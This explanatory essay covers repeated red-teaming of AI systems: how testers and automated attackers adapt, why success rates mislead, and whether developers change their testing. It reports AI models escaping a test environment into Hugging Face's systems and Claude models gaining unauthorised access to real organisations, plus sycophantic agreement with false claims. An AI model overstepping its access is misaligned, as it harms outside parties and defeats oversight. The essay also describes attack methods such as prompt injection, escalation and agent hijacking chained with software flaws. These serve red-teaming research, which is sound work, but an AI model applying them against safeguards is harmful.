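# Repeated red-teaming of the same AI weakness: how testers adapt and whether developers change their testing

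## What the question is and what would answer it

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary or a careless user might. A red teamer may hide an instruction in an email to see whether an AI assistant that summarises the inbox obeys it, or pose as a person in distress to see how a chatbot replies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to early nineteenth-century war games, in which Prussian officers moved blue pieces for their own army and red ones for the enemy. American planners used the same colours in Cold War simulations of the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent teams play the attacker against classified computer systems.

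AI developers adopted red-teaming from security and widened it. A security red team looks for a way into a system, while an AI red team also tries to provoke the model into harmful or simply wrong answers. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined the practice as organised testing to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often together with its developers. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found this definition strikingly vague. It doesn't specify which behaviours testers should look for, who should take part, or how a developer should manage what they find.

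A developer can respond to a finding by repairing the model or by changing how it tests every model from then on. Developers make many repairs, but red teamers often find the same weakness again in the next attempt or the next version. It is much less clear whether these repeated findings ever change how developers test.

### Who tests, when, and with what access

Large companies keep red teams on staff. Microsoft set one up in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). The team only identifies risks and the product teams develop the repairs, so the people who know that a weakness has come back don't decide what to do about it.

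Developers also bring in outsiders. Some of the red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) worked at outsourcing firms contracted to test other companies' systems. Other outside testers include crowdworkers paid by the hour and bounty hunters who work for prizes. Governments have their own testing institutes. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, listed the US and UK AI safety institutes among its pre-release testers, along with private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Some testing is automated, with one language model writing attacks on another, a classifier or a further model grading the replies, and a person reviewing the results.

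What these testers can find depends on which version they get. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access: an early model without safety measures, a model with some of them, a pre-release model with safeguards around it as well, and the released product. A finding on an early model may no longer apply at launch, while testing the released product reveals failures only after users already have it. If a tester sees a failure in the product and then again in an early snapshot of its successor, the developer may not have added the safety measures yet, so the repetition doesn't necessarily mean that a repair failed.

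### When two failures are the same failure

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish an attack's procedure, technique and weakness. The procedure is the exact series of steps that reproduces the attack, the technique is the general method, and the weakness is whatever in the system makes the attack possible. Two failures can match at any of these levels. From here on, "failure mode" refers to the level of the weakness and means a kind of wrong behaviour that many different inputs can trigger through a common cause.

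Take a harmless case, a chatbot that agrees with users' false claims (the fault for which OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in 2025). Suppose that testers log five failures:

| What the user does | Technique | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to teach geography and says that Sydney is Australia's capital; the model agrees | Claimed expertise | Training that rewarded agreement |
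| Sends the identical message to the next version; the model agrees | Claimed expertise | Training that rewarded agreement |
| Claims to be a physicist and says that sound outruns light; the model agrees | Claimed expertise | Training that rewarded agreement |
| Claims no expertise but repeats that 7 × 8 is 54 until the model gives in | Insistence | Training that rewarded agreement |
| Asks for the capital of Australia; the model answers Sydney | None | Missing knowledge |

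A tester who counts identical prompts finds one repeat in this log, the resent geography message. A tester who counts prompts that use the same technique also includes the physicist prompt and finds two. If the tester counts prompts with the same suspected cause, the multiplication prompt is included as well, for a total of three. The plain question about the capital produces the same wrong answer as the geography teacher's message, but it isn't a repeat because the model lacks the fact in that case, rather than giving up a fact it has.

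The cause is the level that matters most to a developer deciding what to test next, but nobody can observe it directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after a prompt has produced a harmful reply, the red team still does not know how likely that prompt or a similar one is to do so again, why it worked, or what other prompts might work. The third column of the table therefore lists hypotheses, and a tester who writes "same root cause" in a bug report is usually guessing. A hypothesis can gain support, for instance if a change to the training that rewarded agreement also fixes the multiplication failure.

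Computer security has long used one public catalogue for types of weakness (CWE) and another for individual flaws in particular products (CVE). *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes that security red teams do the same for AI weaknesses that have no known fix, recording the class once and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. Twenty new attacks in a known class would then add twenty vulnerability entries but no new class of weakness.

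A high number of repeat reports can also result from how testers choose what to probe. Feffer and colleagues found that some red teamers with limited time kept probing the same risk area because it easily produced harmful outputs, while harder areas may have gone untested. A developer can infer from such reports that the weakness is easy to trigger, but not that it is the model's worst.

### What a success rate measures

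One common measure is the number of repeats. The other is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the failure under a stated set of prompts, number of tries and grading rule. People tend to quote the percentage without those conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information this leaves out.

The number of tries per prompt can change an attack's measured success rate. Earlier researchers had put 160 supposedly harmful prompts to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, once each and with no attack technique, and reported a success rate of 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts 50 times each and counted a prompt as successful if any of the 50 replies was, which gave a rate of 0.83. They also used a different grader and increased the randomness of the model's replies, so the extra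 tries don't explain the whole gap, but they added no attack technique. They also criticize a published comparison of two jailbreaks (methods for getting round a model's refusals) that reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, because the method with the higher rate had 392 tries at each prompt and the other had one.

A high success rate is also weak evidence of danger when many of the prompts don't clearly break the developer's rules. One of the 160 prompts was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable reading of those rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten prompts on political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

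Then there is the grader, often itself a language model. It makes two kinds of error, missing real failures and flagging good answers, and the rate that it reports will on average be

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of good answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured failure rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. The paper's figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A reader comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that the second system is weaker.

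The same applies to the chatbot that agrees too readily. "It accepted false claims 30% of the time" cannot be interpreted without knowing which claims were used, how many chances the model had to give in, and whether "you may be right, though most maps say Canberra" counts as agreement. If any of these changes between the tests before and after a repair, the two percentages cannot show whether the repair worked. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means in practice that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

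A red team doesn't need a rate to prove that a failure can happen. A single transcript is enough, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism.

### What a developer can do about a finding

When the developer receives the report about the geography teacher, the easiest response is an instance fix, a repair that covers only the particular inputs testers reported. The developer trains the model on the teacher's message paired with the correct reply. The next version tells the teacher Canberra but still agrees with the physicist.

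A class fix addresses the shared cause and should also stop inputs that nobody has reported yet. Here the developer might find what in the training rewarded agreement and remove it, or train the model across many subjects to keep a correct answer under pressure. Either approach should fix both the physicist case and the multiplication case. It can also overcorrect and make the model contradict users who are right, much as safety fixes often make models refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

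Or the developer can change its testing process: what it tests, with which methods and testers, at what stage, and which results can stop a release. It might decide that before every launch, testers will use long conversations to press the model to accept false claims that weren't used in the repair, and that a bad result will hold back the launch. This changes the chance of catching the fault next time but doesn't alter the current model, which may go on agreeing that Sydney is the capital. The smallest such change is to add a regression test that every later model must pass, using the geography message. This does change what the developer tests, but it only guards against failure on that one message, and a developer could collect hundreds of such tests without ever looking for the failure mode behind them.

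Real cases mix these responses. Microsoft's red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated component through which an attacker might reach internal resources. The team responsible for the application made an instance fix by updating the component, which closed the reported hole. They also cut it off from the internal network, which is close to a class fix because it should contain other holes of the same type. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention no new test.

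OpenAI went further with its image generator, DALL-E 3, by turning some of its red teamers' findings into tests it could run again. The red teamers had found gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI had a language model generate many similar prompts from the testers' prompts, then built automated evaluations for some of these areas.

Advice on red teaming can easily leave out this last response. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming without a feedback loop becomes "merely a performative exercise". They say the loop should include tracking issues, ranking them by risk, putting mitigations in place, and checking that the fixes cause no new problems. They also call for continuing evaluation, but every step they list concerns the repair, so a developer could follow them all and still run the same tests next year.

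### What would count as evidence

A developer that changes its tests after red teamers keep finding a weakness has not necessarily changed them because of it. Developers revise their tests all the time, for new products, new laws and new capabilities. To credit repeated probing with a change, four things should hold:

1. Testers reported the finding, more than once, before the change.
2. The developer gave the finding as its reason.
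3. A later document shows the new test in use, for example a system card, in which a developer reports how it tested a model before release and what it found.
4. No other trigger explains the change better.

Ahmad and colleagues describe a case that partly answers the question. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants such as Base64, a scheme that writes data as ordinary characters, and these findings "prompted" OpenAI to invest in further evaluations of whether one model could encode a text for another to decode. The discovery came before the new evaluations, and the company gives it as the reason for them. A later system card with results from those evaluations would supply the third element. But Ahmad and colleagues don't mention testers returning to the behavior after a repair, so the case supports the claim that red teaming can shape testing and leaves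 open whether repeated red teaming adds anything.

The fourth condition matters most, as an episode from July 2026 shows. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its past cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic re-examined its testing and published its reason, but that reason was another company's accident, not testers returning to a known weakness in Claude. Political pressure can also prompt a developer to act. When OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside organisations assess its safety work from within, it said that the arrangement also supported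 its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Some real changes will fail this standard, because a developer may have several reasons for changing a test and publish only one, or may change a test and never mention it.

Companies choose which cases to publish. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the firms that build the models. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found that only three had led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues write that developers "might choose to disclose" the scope of the testing and selected examples that influenced decisions. Outside evaluators work under similar terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March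 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information could appear.

The assessors who entered OpenAI in November may see more, since the company has promised them source code, training data and discussions with staff. It is unclear whether they will see why a test changed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

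Companies choose which cases to publish, and it is hard to know whether the published cases overstate or understate how often repeated findings change testing. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors. That gives a company a reason to publish findings that led to a better test and keep quiet about those that did not. But a company may also hide a good new test so that nobody can prepare for it. The published cases can therefore show that repeated findings sometimes change testing, but not how often.

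## How human red-teamers change their methods

Testers differ in what they do after finding a weakness, and a developer learns that it has come back only if a tester returns to it. For example, a tester who has just got a chatbot to agree that Sydney is Australia's capital can send the same message again, reword it, extend the conversation, use the failure as one step in a larger attack, try another part of the product, or write up the finding and look for something else. Two reports of "the same weakness" can therefore be based on quite different tests.

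The most detailed account of these choices, *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), draws on interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, during the first weeks of ChatGPT. The researchers began with the most active posters in online discussions, asked each one to suggest others, and invited participants to attack a model live on a shared screen. A few interviewees belonged to professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

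Inie and colleagues drew up a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the recordings. A technique is a concrete trick, such as writing in very formal language, and a strategy is the broader idea behind it, such as changing the style of the prompt. The strategies fall into five groups: changing the prompt's language or code, persuading the model as one might persuade a person, describing a world with different rules, wrapping the request in fiction or role-play, and a mixed group that includes regenerating the reply and asking the model itself for ideas. The researchers chose not to count how many people used each one, so the list doesn't show how often testers use them or how well they work.

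The interviewed red-teamers noticed that techniques go out of date sooner than strategies. One had heard that the standard wording for prompt injection (instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes) no longer worked on Anthropic's model, and he wondered whether the attack had worked only from early to late 2022. But in 2025, US government testers used the same strategy against an OpenAI product and succeeded about half the time. When a developer blocks one technique, testers can still use the strategy behind it to develop another.

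### Repeating and rewording

Resending the same prompt takes the least effort, and it is necessary because models answer with some randomness. If a prompt produces a bad reply 12% of the time, a tester who retries it once has an 88% chance of seeing a good reply and may decide that the first failure was a fluke, or that the developer has fixed it. Ten independent tries give a 1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72% chance of at least one failure. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues warned that some testers regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and announce that the model is 12% toxic, even though they have tested only one prompt.

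Some researchers who red-team for publication also do not know whether to count a prompt as a successful attack if it works on one try and not on the next. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, for which they interviewed 22 people for 40 to 60 minutes each about how they make and use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke failures. Twelve had created a dataset and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are a better guide to academic practice than to what company red teams do.

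Repeating an input shows how reliably it triggers the failure, but the tester has to change the input to learn how far the weakness extends. Inie and colleagues' interviewees swapped in synonyms, changed the tone, typed in capitals or added examples. If the chatbot stops agreeing about Sydney when the tester drops the word "teacher", the failure may depend on that word. If the failure persists through twenty rewordings, an instance fix for the original message won't help much.

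Switching languages is a harder test for a model than rewording a prompt. One participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether using a mobile phone for long periods would affect his eyesight. In English, it told him sarcastically that he would ruin his vision. In Chinese, it told him not to worry and to carry on. Another participant found that sentences mixing several languages could draw unsafe answers from a model that was safe in each language alone. A developer who checks a fix only in English would miss both problems.

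Some evidence suggests that testers do better by reworking a promising prompt than by starting afresh. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites attack prompts from the perspective of a persona, such as a particular kind of user. All 11 participants altered the tool's versions themselves and reached successful attacks that way. The paper suggests that working further on these altered prompts is more productive than drafting more personas. This is weak evidence at best, because the study had only 11 participants and they chose for themselves how to proceed.

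Testers' persistence can also hide a developer's progress. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers, offered a cash bounty for success, refined their attacks step by step on GPT-5-Mini and on a version with extra training in which instructions to prioritize when they conflict. The testers made more attempts per task against the version with extra training and still succeeded less. A developer who received only the successful attacks would see the same weakness again and might conclude that the training had failed, even though succeeding had become harder.

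### Longer conversations

Some failures appear only after several turns. Inie and colleagues list a technique called escalating, in which the tester gets the model to accept something small and then asks for slightly more each time. A tester could get the chatbot to agree first that Sydney is Australia's largest city, then that it is the most important one, and finally that it is the capital.

Testers vary widely in how long they keep trying. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tried to draw harmful replies from a model in sessions of up to 45 minutes. They made 82 attempts, of which the researchers judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Attempts took between 1 and 26 turns, with an average of 6.7. These figures don't show that longer conversations work better, since a tester who succeeds on the first turn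 has no reason to go on. An experiment that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite gives better evidence, finding that certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English.

Yet 19 of their 22 interviewees tested single messages only. Convenience may explain part of this, because a single message is easy to store, rerun and grade. A failure on the fifteenth turn depends on fourteen earlier replies that the model may not give again, so a tester often can't replay the original conversation to show that the weakness has returned. Testers can also lose control of long conversations. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees complained that once a model had put werewolves in a story, the only way to get them out was to undo the turns that had brought them in. Others started a new session for the same reason.

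The length of a conversation also affects how much some results matter. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who goads a model for twenty turns will hardly be shocked when it says something offensive. But a model that reveals private information on the twentieth turn is still dangerous.

### Combining weaknesses

A weakness that looks harmless alone can become serious when combined with another. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team had early access to the product, which helped them understand how it was built, and later attacked the released version.

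The team found two new conventional software vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made both flaws impossible to exploit.

The testers kept analysing two bugs that were harmless on their own, and found that they could get past the protections by combining the bugs with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. They used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the vulnerabilities immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

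Combining weaknesses corrected a wrong judgement of severity here, which repeating or rewording the attacks would not have done. But it is harder to staff, because CAISI needed people who understood both conventional security and AI agents.

Such a chain succeeds only when every step does, so it can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. The hijacking must therefore have worked at least about half the time in CAISI's trials. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials or say which step it repaired. The choice of step matters because fixing one of the software flaws would break the chain without making the agent any harder to hijack. Another tester could then pair the same hijacking with a different flaw and report what looked like a new attack.

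### Moving elsewhere

Both software flaws that CAISI found lay outside the language model. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming concentrates too much on the model and neglects the rest of the system, including its data, its interfaces and the people who use it. On this view, a tester who has repeatedly got past a model's refusals would do better to examine the software around it. The UK AI Security Institute found such faults during its repeated rounds of testing with OpenAI, in product settings that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. Limited access makes this harder, because an outsider who sees only a chat window can't tell which component failed.

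The tester can also leave the weakness alone and look for a different one. Continuing to work on a known weakness leaves less time to find others, but there is no set point at which to switch. Inie and colleagues compare attacks on models to "wicked problems", a planning-theory term for problems that, among other things, have no clear stopping point. Apart from the professionals, most of their interviewees spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

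One interviewee used a grid with ten to twenty methods of attack along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other. Testing each combination shows where the model is most likely to fail, and empty cells show which combinations nobody has tried. But most interviewees kept no structured record of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should. Without one, a tester can easily mistake an old failure for a new one.

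Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 researchers, 20 of whom saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged the result by its success rate, coverage of the space and diversity. A tester can raise the success rate by returning to a weakness that works, but has to leave it to cover more of the space. Managers sometimes settle this conflict by telling testers to avoid known attacks.

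People may also still be better than machines at looking for new kinds of attack. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated red-teamer from OpenAI, reports that the system had a higher average success rate than human testers, but adds that humans may find classes of attack that it missed.

### From single jailbreaks to systematic flaws

What testers do after their first success also depends on what someone will pay for. A public contest in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, shows how quickly they adjust. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants filed 200 reports in two days on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Several of the paper's authors work for the institute, and most of the judges came from there or from the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation.

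Participants in the contest had to show that a model card written by the organisers was wrong or left out an important danger. A model card is a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. According to one of the prizewinners, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the organisers claimed in the card that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer would not disprove that claim, so a participant challenging it had to show that the model's refusal rate was below 95%.

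Most participants sent in jailbreaks anyway. The judges returned most reports at the first stage of review, most often because the report was another example of a known failure mode. During the first day, the judges introduced two levels of payment, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and earn $50 for each, and they soon flooded the judges with them. At the end of that day, the judges announced that they would pay for a jailbreak only if it demonstrated a more general failure.

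One security engineer had relied on jailbreaks and found the stricter rules frustrating. After several talks with the judges, he began showing that whole kinds of request got past the filter. He earned $2,350 in total, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

The winner who wrote for CSET changed methods in a similar way. The first submission was a jailbreak that relied on switching between languages, and the winner added statistics to it after the judges advised doing so. Then the winner noticed that the model card didn't mention legal advice, and asked the model to summarise laws that did not exist. The model readily invented their contents. The winner submitted eight such prompts, each with its success rate, but the judges wanted twenty. The winner wrote twelve more and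 received the prize for the best single submission.

A developer learns much more from twenty prompts on one theme than from twenty unrelated jailbreaks, because the themed prompts show that the model is unsuitable for a whole type of use. They don't establish a cause, and since one person wrote them all to the same pattern, they may overstate how widespread the fault is. The organisers' fix during the contest was to change the model card to warn users against relying on the model for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expected later versions of OLMo and its filter to benefit from the reports.

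The organisers also discovered that many of the reports described, directly or indirectly, the effects of one permissive setting. OLMo ran behind a separate filter, WildGuard, which checked for harmful requests. When WildGuard caught one, the contest's set-up sent the request to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Participants did not know about this arrangement, and a count of their jailbreaks would have made the one setting look like many separate weaknesses. The count also depended on payment, as participants submitted more single jailbreaks when the judges paid $50 for them.

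### Reused prompts and repeated instructions

Testers in different places can also find the same weakness because they started from the same material. Ten people in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study reused datasets. Some did so because they found little else available when they began, and others because they needed the same prompts to compare their results fairly with earlier papers.

Teams that reuse public collections of prompts inherit the choices of whoever built them. A team that draws on BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm, will look for those 14 kinds of harm. The interviewees rarely questioned such categories once they had adopted them. The collections also contain less variety than their size suggests. One participant said BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions, but most of the sentences reword the same action. Another said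 much the same of AdvBench, a widely used set of 500 entries. If two teams use AdvBench on successive versions of a model and report the same weakness, the second result shows that the weakness persists, but not how it compares with weaknesses that AdvBench leaves out.

The instructions testers receive before an exercise can have a similar effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much these instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from "make the AI behave badly" to one named risk with its own subcategories.

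The researchers then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set nine ways, naming one of three risk domains (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm) at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and aimed them at five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. The researchers dropped faulty responses, and another model graded the remaining 20,812.

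What the attacker was instructed to look for affected its success nearly as much as which model it attacked. A typical change of risk domain (one standard deviation in the statistical model) multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. From a success rate of 17%, close to the experiment's average, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

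Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them) and less often when they explicitly defined harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7%). Both comparisons are weaker evidence because they are between groups of the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. More detail about the risk sometimes lowered the success rate. On GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions referred to physical harm in general and about 5% of the time when they were more specific.

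Feffer and colleagues compared the effects of domain and model using only three domains and five targets, too few to estimate a typical change precisely. The effect of the domain also can't be attributed to wording alone, since a model may really be weaker against psychological harm than against physical harm. No people took part, and the attacker was a language model. A replication with a stronger attacker gave the same pattern, but the researchers say that simulations can't replace studies of human testers.

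Testers probably follow their instructions at least partly, so a repeated finding may partly reflect repeated instructions. Suppose a developer asks its testers every year to check whether the chatbot gives in to false claims from self-declared experts, and every year they report that it does. The finding is real, but the testers were told to look for it each time. It would be more convincing if a second team, with a different brief and its own prompts, ran into the same failure without looking for it.

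## How automated red-teaming systems adapt

Human red-teaming is slow and expensive, so developers also use language models to write attacks. These systems use a score to choose their next attempt, and the scoring rule largely determines whether they keep returning to one weakness or look for others.

### The basic loop

Most automated systems repeat four steps. An attacker model proposes an input, the target model responds, an automated grader (the judge) scores the response, and the attacker uses the score to write its next input. Against the chatbot that gives in to false claims, the attacker might pose as a geography teacher who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital. If the chatbot answers Canberra, the judge records a failed attack, and the attacker might next invent a second teacher who agrees with the first.

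An attacker can adapt within one episode, meaning a series of attempts at one goal. Its weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training, stay the same. It improves only because it can read its earlier attempts and their results, which it loses when the episode ends. A developer can also train the attacker across many episodes, usually by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A trained attacker is then more likely to try what worked before from the start of each new episode.

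*GPT-Red* allows a rough comparison of human and automated attackers. OpenAI's researchers took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest and aimed new attacks at GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 wrote attacks without access to the target, it did about as well as the human contestants. It did much better once it could try drafts on the target and revise them. The GPT-Red attacker, which had both this access and special training, did best. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

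Some systems keep a memory across episodes without retraining. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that records how often each combination of attacks has worked and uses that record to choose the next. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded in 82% of cases against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% for the best rival method. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 69% of cases, compared with 76% for the same rival. Remembering past successes saves effort, but it also steers the system back to weaknesses it has already found.

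### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

An attacker that earns its reward only for success has no reason to look for a second weakness. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, examined how this narrowing happens. In each round the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier marked every reply as a success or a failure. The training then compared each attack with the whole group of 16 for the same request:

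advantage = (attack's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the wording of the successes more likely and that of the failures less likely. Four successes with the same trick get the same scores as four with different tricks. A trick that works once in a hundred tries will mostly turn up among the failures, and training will suppress it.

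Tava's attacker became more effective and more repetitive as it trained. Before training, about 4% of its attacks succeeded against the original target. After 24 rounds of training both the attacker and the target, 84% did. Over the same period, the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request fell by 45%. In the last four rounds, more than 80% of the attacks opened with the same four words. In three earlier runs, attacks that presented the request as hypothetical grew from 7–8% of all attacks to between 41% and 74%.

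To test whether retraining the target forces the attacker to find new attacks, Tava ran the same attacker against a target that never changed. Retraining delayed the loss of variety in the attacks but did not prevent it. By round 12, attacks on the unchanging target had lost half their variety, while those on the retrained target had lost only 11%. By round 24, the losses were almost equal, at 48% and 45%.

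During the first 12 rounds, attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than other attacks, so the attacker benefited from trying similar ones. This advantage was about as large just after an update to the target as between updates. But each update was only about 12 training steps, and a more thorough repair might have had more effect. Tava also had only one run of each kind and one judge, and no human checked the judge's verdicts.

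### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to pay the attacker for trying something different. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) trains the attacker to maximise the average of

judge's score − β × (drift from a reference model) + λ₁ × (unpredictability) + λ₂ × (novelty).

The drift penalty keeps the attacker close to an existing language model, and the unpredictability bonus discourages it from settling on one output. β and the two λs set how much each part counts. The full formula has several novelty terms, which measure how little an attack's text resembles earlier attacks. Each repetition makes an attack less novel, so the reward for even a reliable attack falls.

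A toy case shows how this changes the attacker's behaviour. Suppose that the chatbot gives in to claimed expertise (weakness A) 60% of the time and to mere insistence (weakness B) 10% of the time. With a reward for success alone, the attacker ends up trying only A. Now let the reward for each kind of attack be its success rate minus its share of past attempts. As long as A pays better, the attacker uses it more, which raises A's share and lowers its reward. Effort settles where both pay the same. If *a* is A's share of the attempts,

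0.60 − *a* = 0.10 − (1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.75.

The attacker therefore spends 75% of its effort on A and 25% on B. The developer then repairs A, and its success rate drops to 5%. Now

0.05 − *a* = 0.10 − (1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.475.

A's share falls to 47.5%, and B's rises to 52.5%. Nearly half of the attempts still test the repaired weakness, which helps a developer check whether the repair holds. But in every 1,000 attempts, successful attacks through insistence rise from 25 to about 53, although the chatbot is no weaker against insistence than before. A developer who looked only at the count might think that repairing A had damaged something else.

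Rewarding novelty also lowers the attacker's success rate before the repair, to 475 in 1,000 attempts, compared with 600 if it tried only A. The result also depends on how heavily the reward weights novelty. If the share of past attempts carried half the weight, the attacker would put all its effort back into A.

Real red-teaming systems aren't given weaknesses labelled A and B, so they have to judge from an attack's text whether it is new, usually by comparing it with earlier attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran the curiosity method for comparison and measured similarity only to attacks from the last ten batches, so an attack that the system had dropped for longer than that would count as new again.

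A bigger difficulty is that new wording can pass for a new idea. The attacker could describe the geography teacher in a hundred ways and collect a novelty reward each time without ever trying insistence. In Tava's results, the measure based on meaning fell by roughly half over the 24 rounds, while a measure based on shared three-word phrases hardly changed. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that the trained prompt-injection attackers it studied could also satisfy rewards for diversity by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of a separate collection of attacks stopped growing during training. *PIPETTE* proposes keeping a running dictionary of strategies and rewarding attacks that the dictionary doesn't yet cover.

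Varying the targets can also help diversify attacks. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments for *GPT-Red*, attackers that faced a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers then trained against many targets with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In a test with nine fixed targets, attacks that succeeded against one did not always succeed against the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses.

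### Training the attacker and the target together

A system can also use each round of attacks to fix the target model, then attack it again. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this at Meta. They started the attacker and the target from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand, most for training and the rest for testing.

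In each round, the attacker received a prompt that had worked before and wrote a similar one. The target answered, and two reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, scored it for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target trained on its answers that scored well on both measures. Microsoft later ran a similar cycle for its Phi-3 models with people leading the attacks, and other researchers have paired a "hacker" with a "fixer" to close loopholes in benchmarks.

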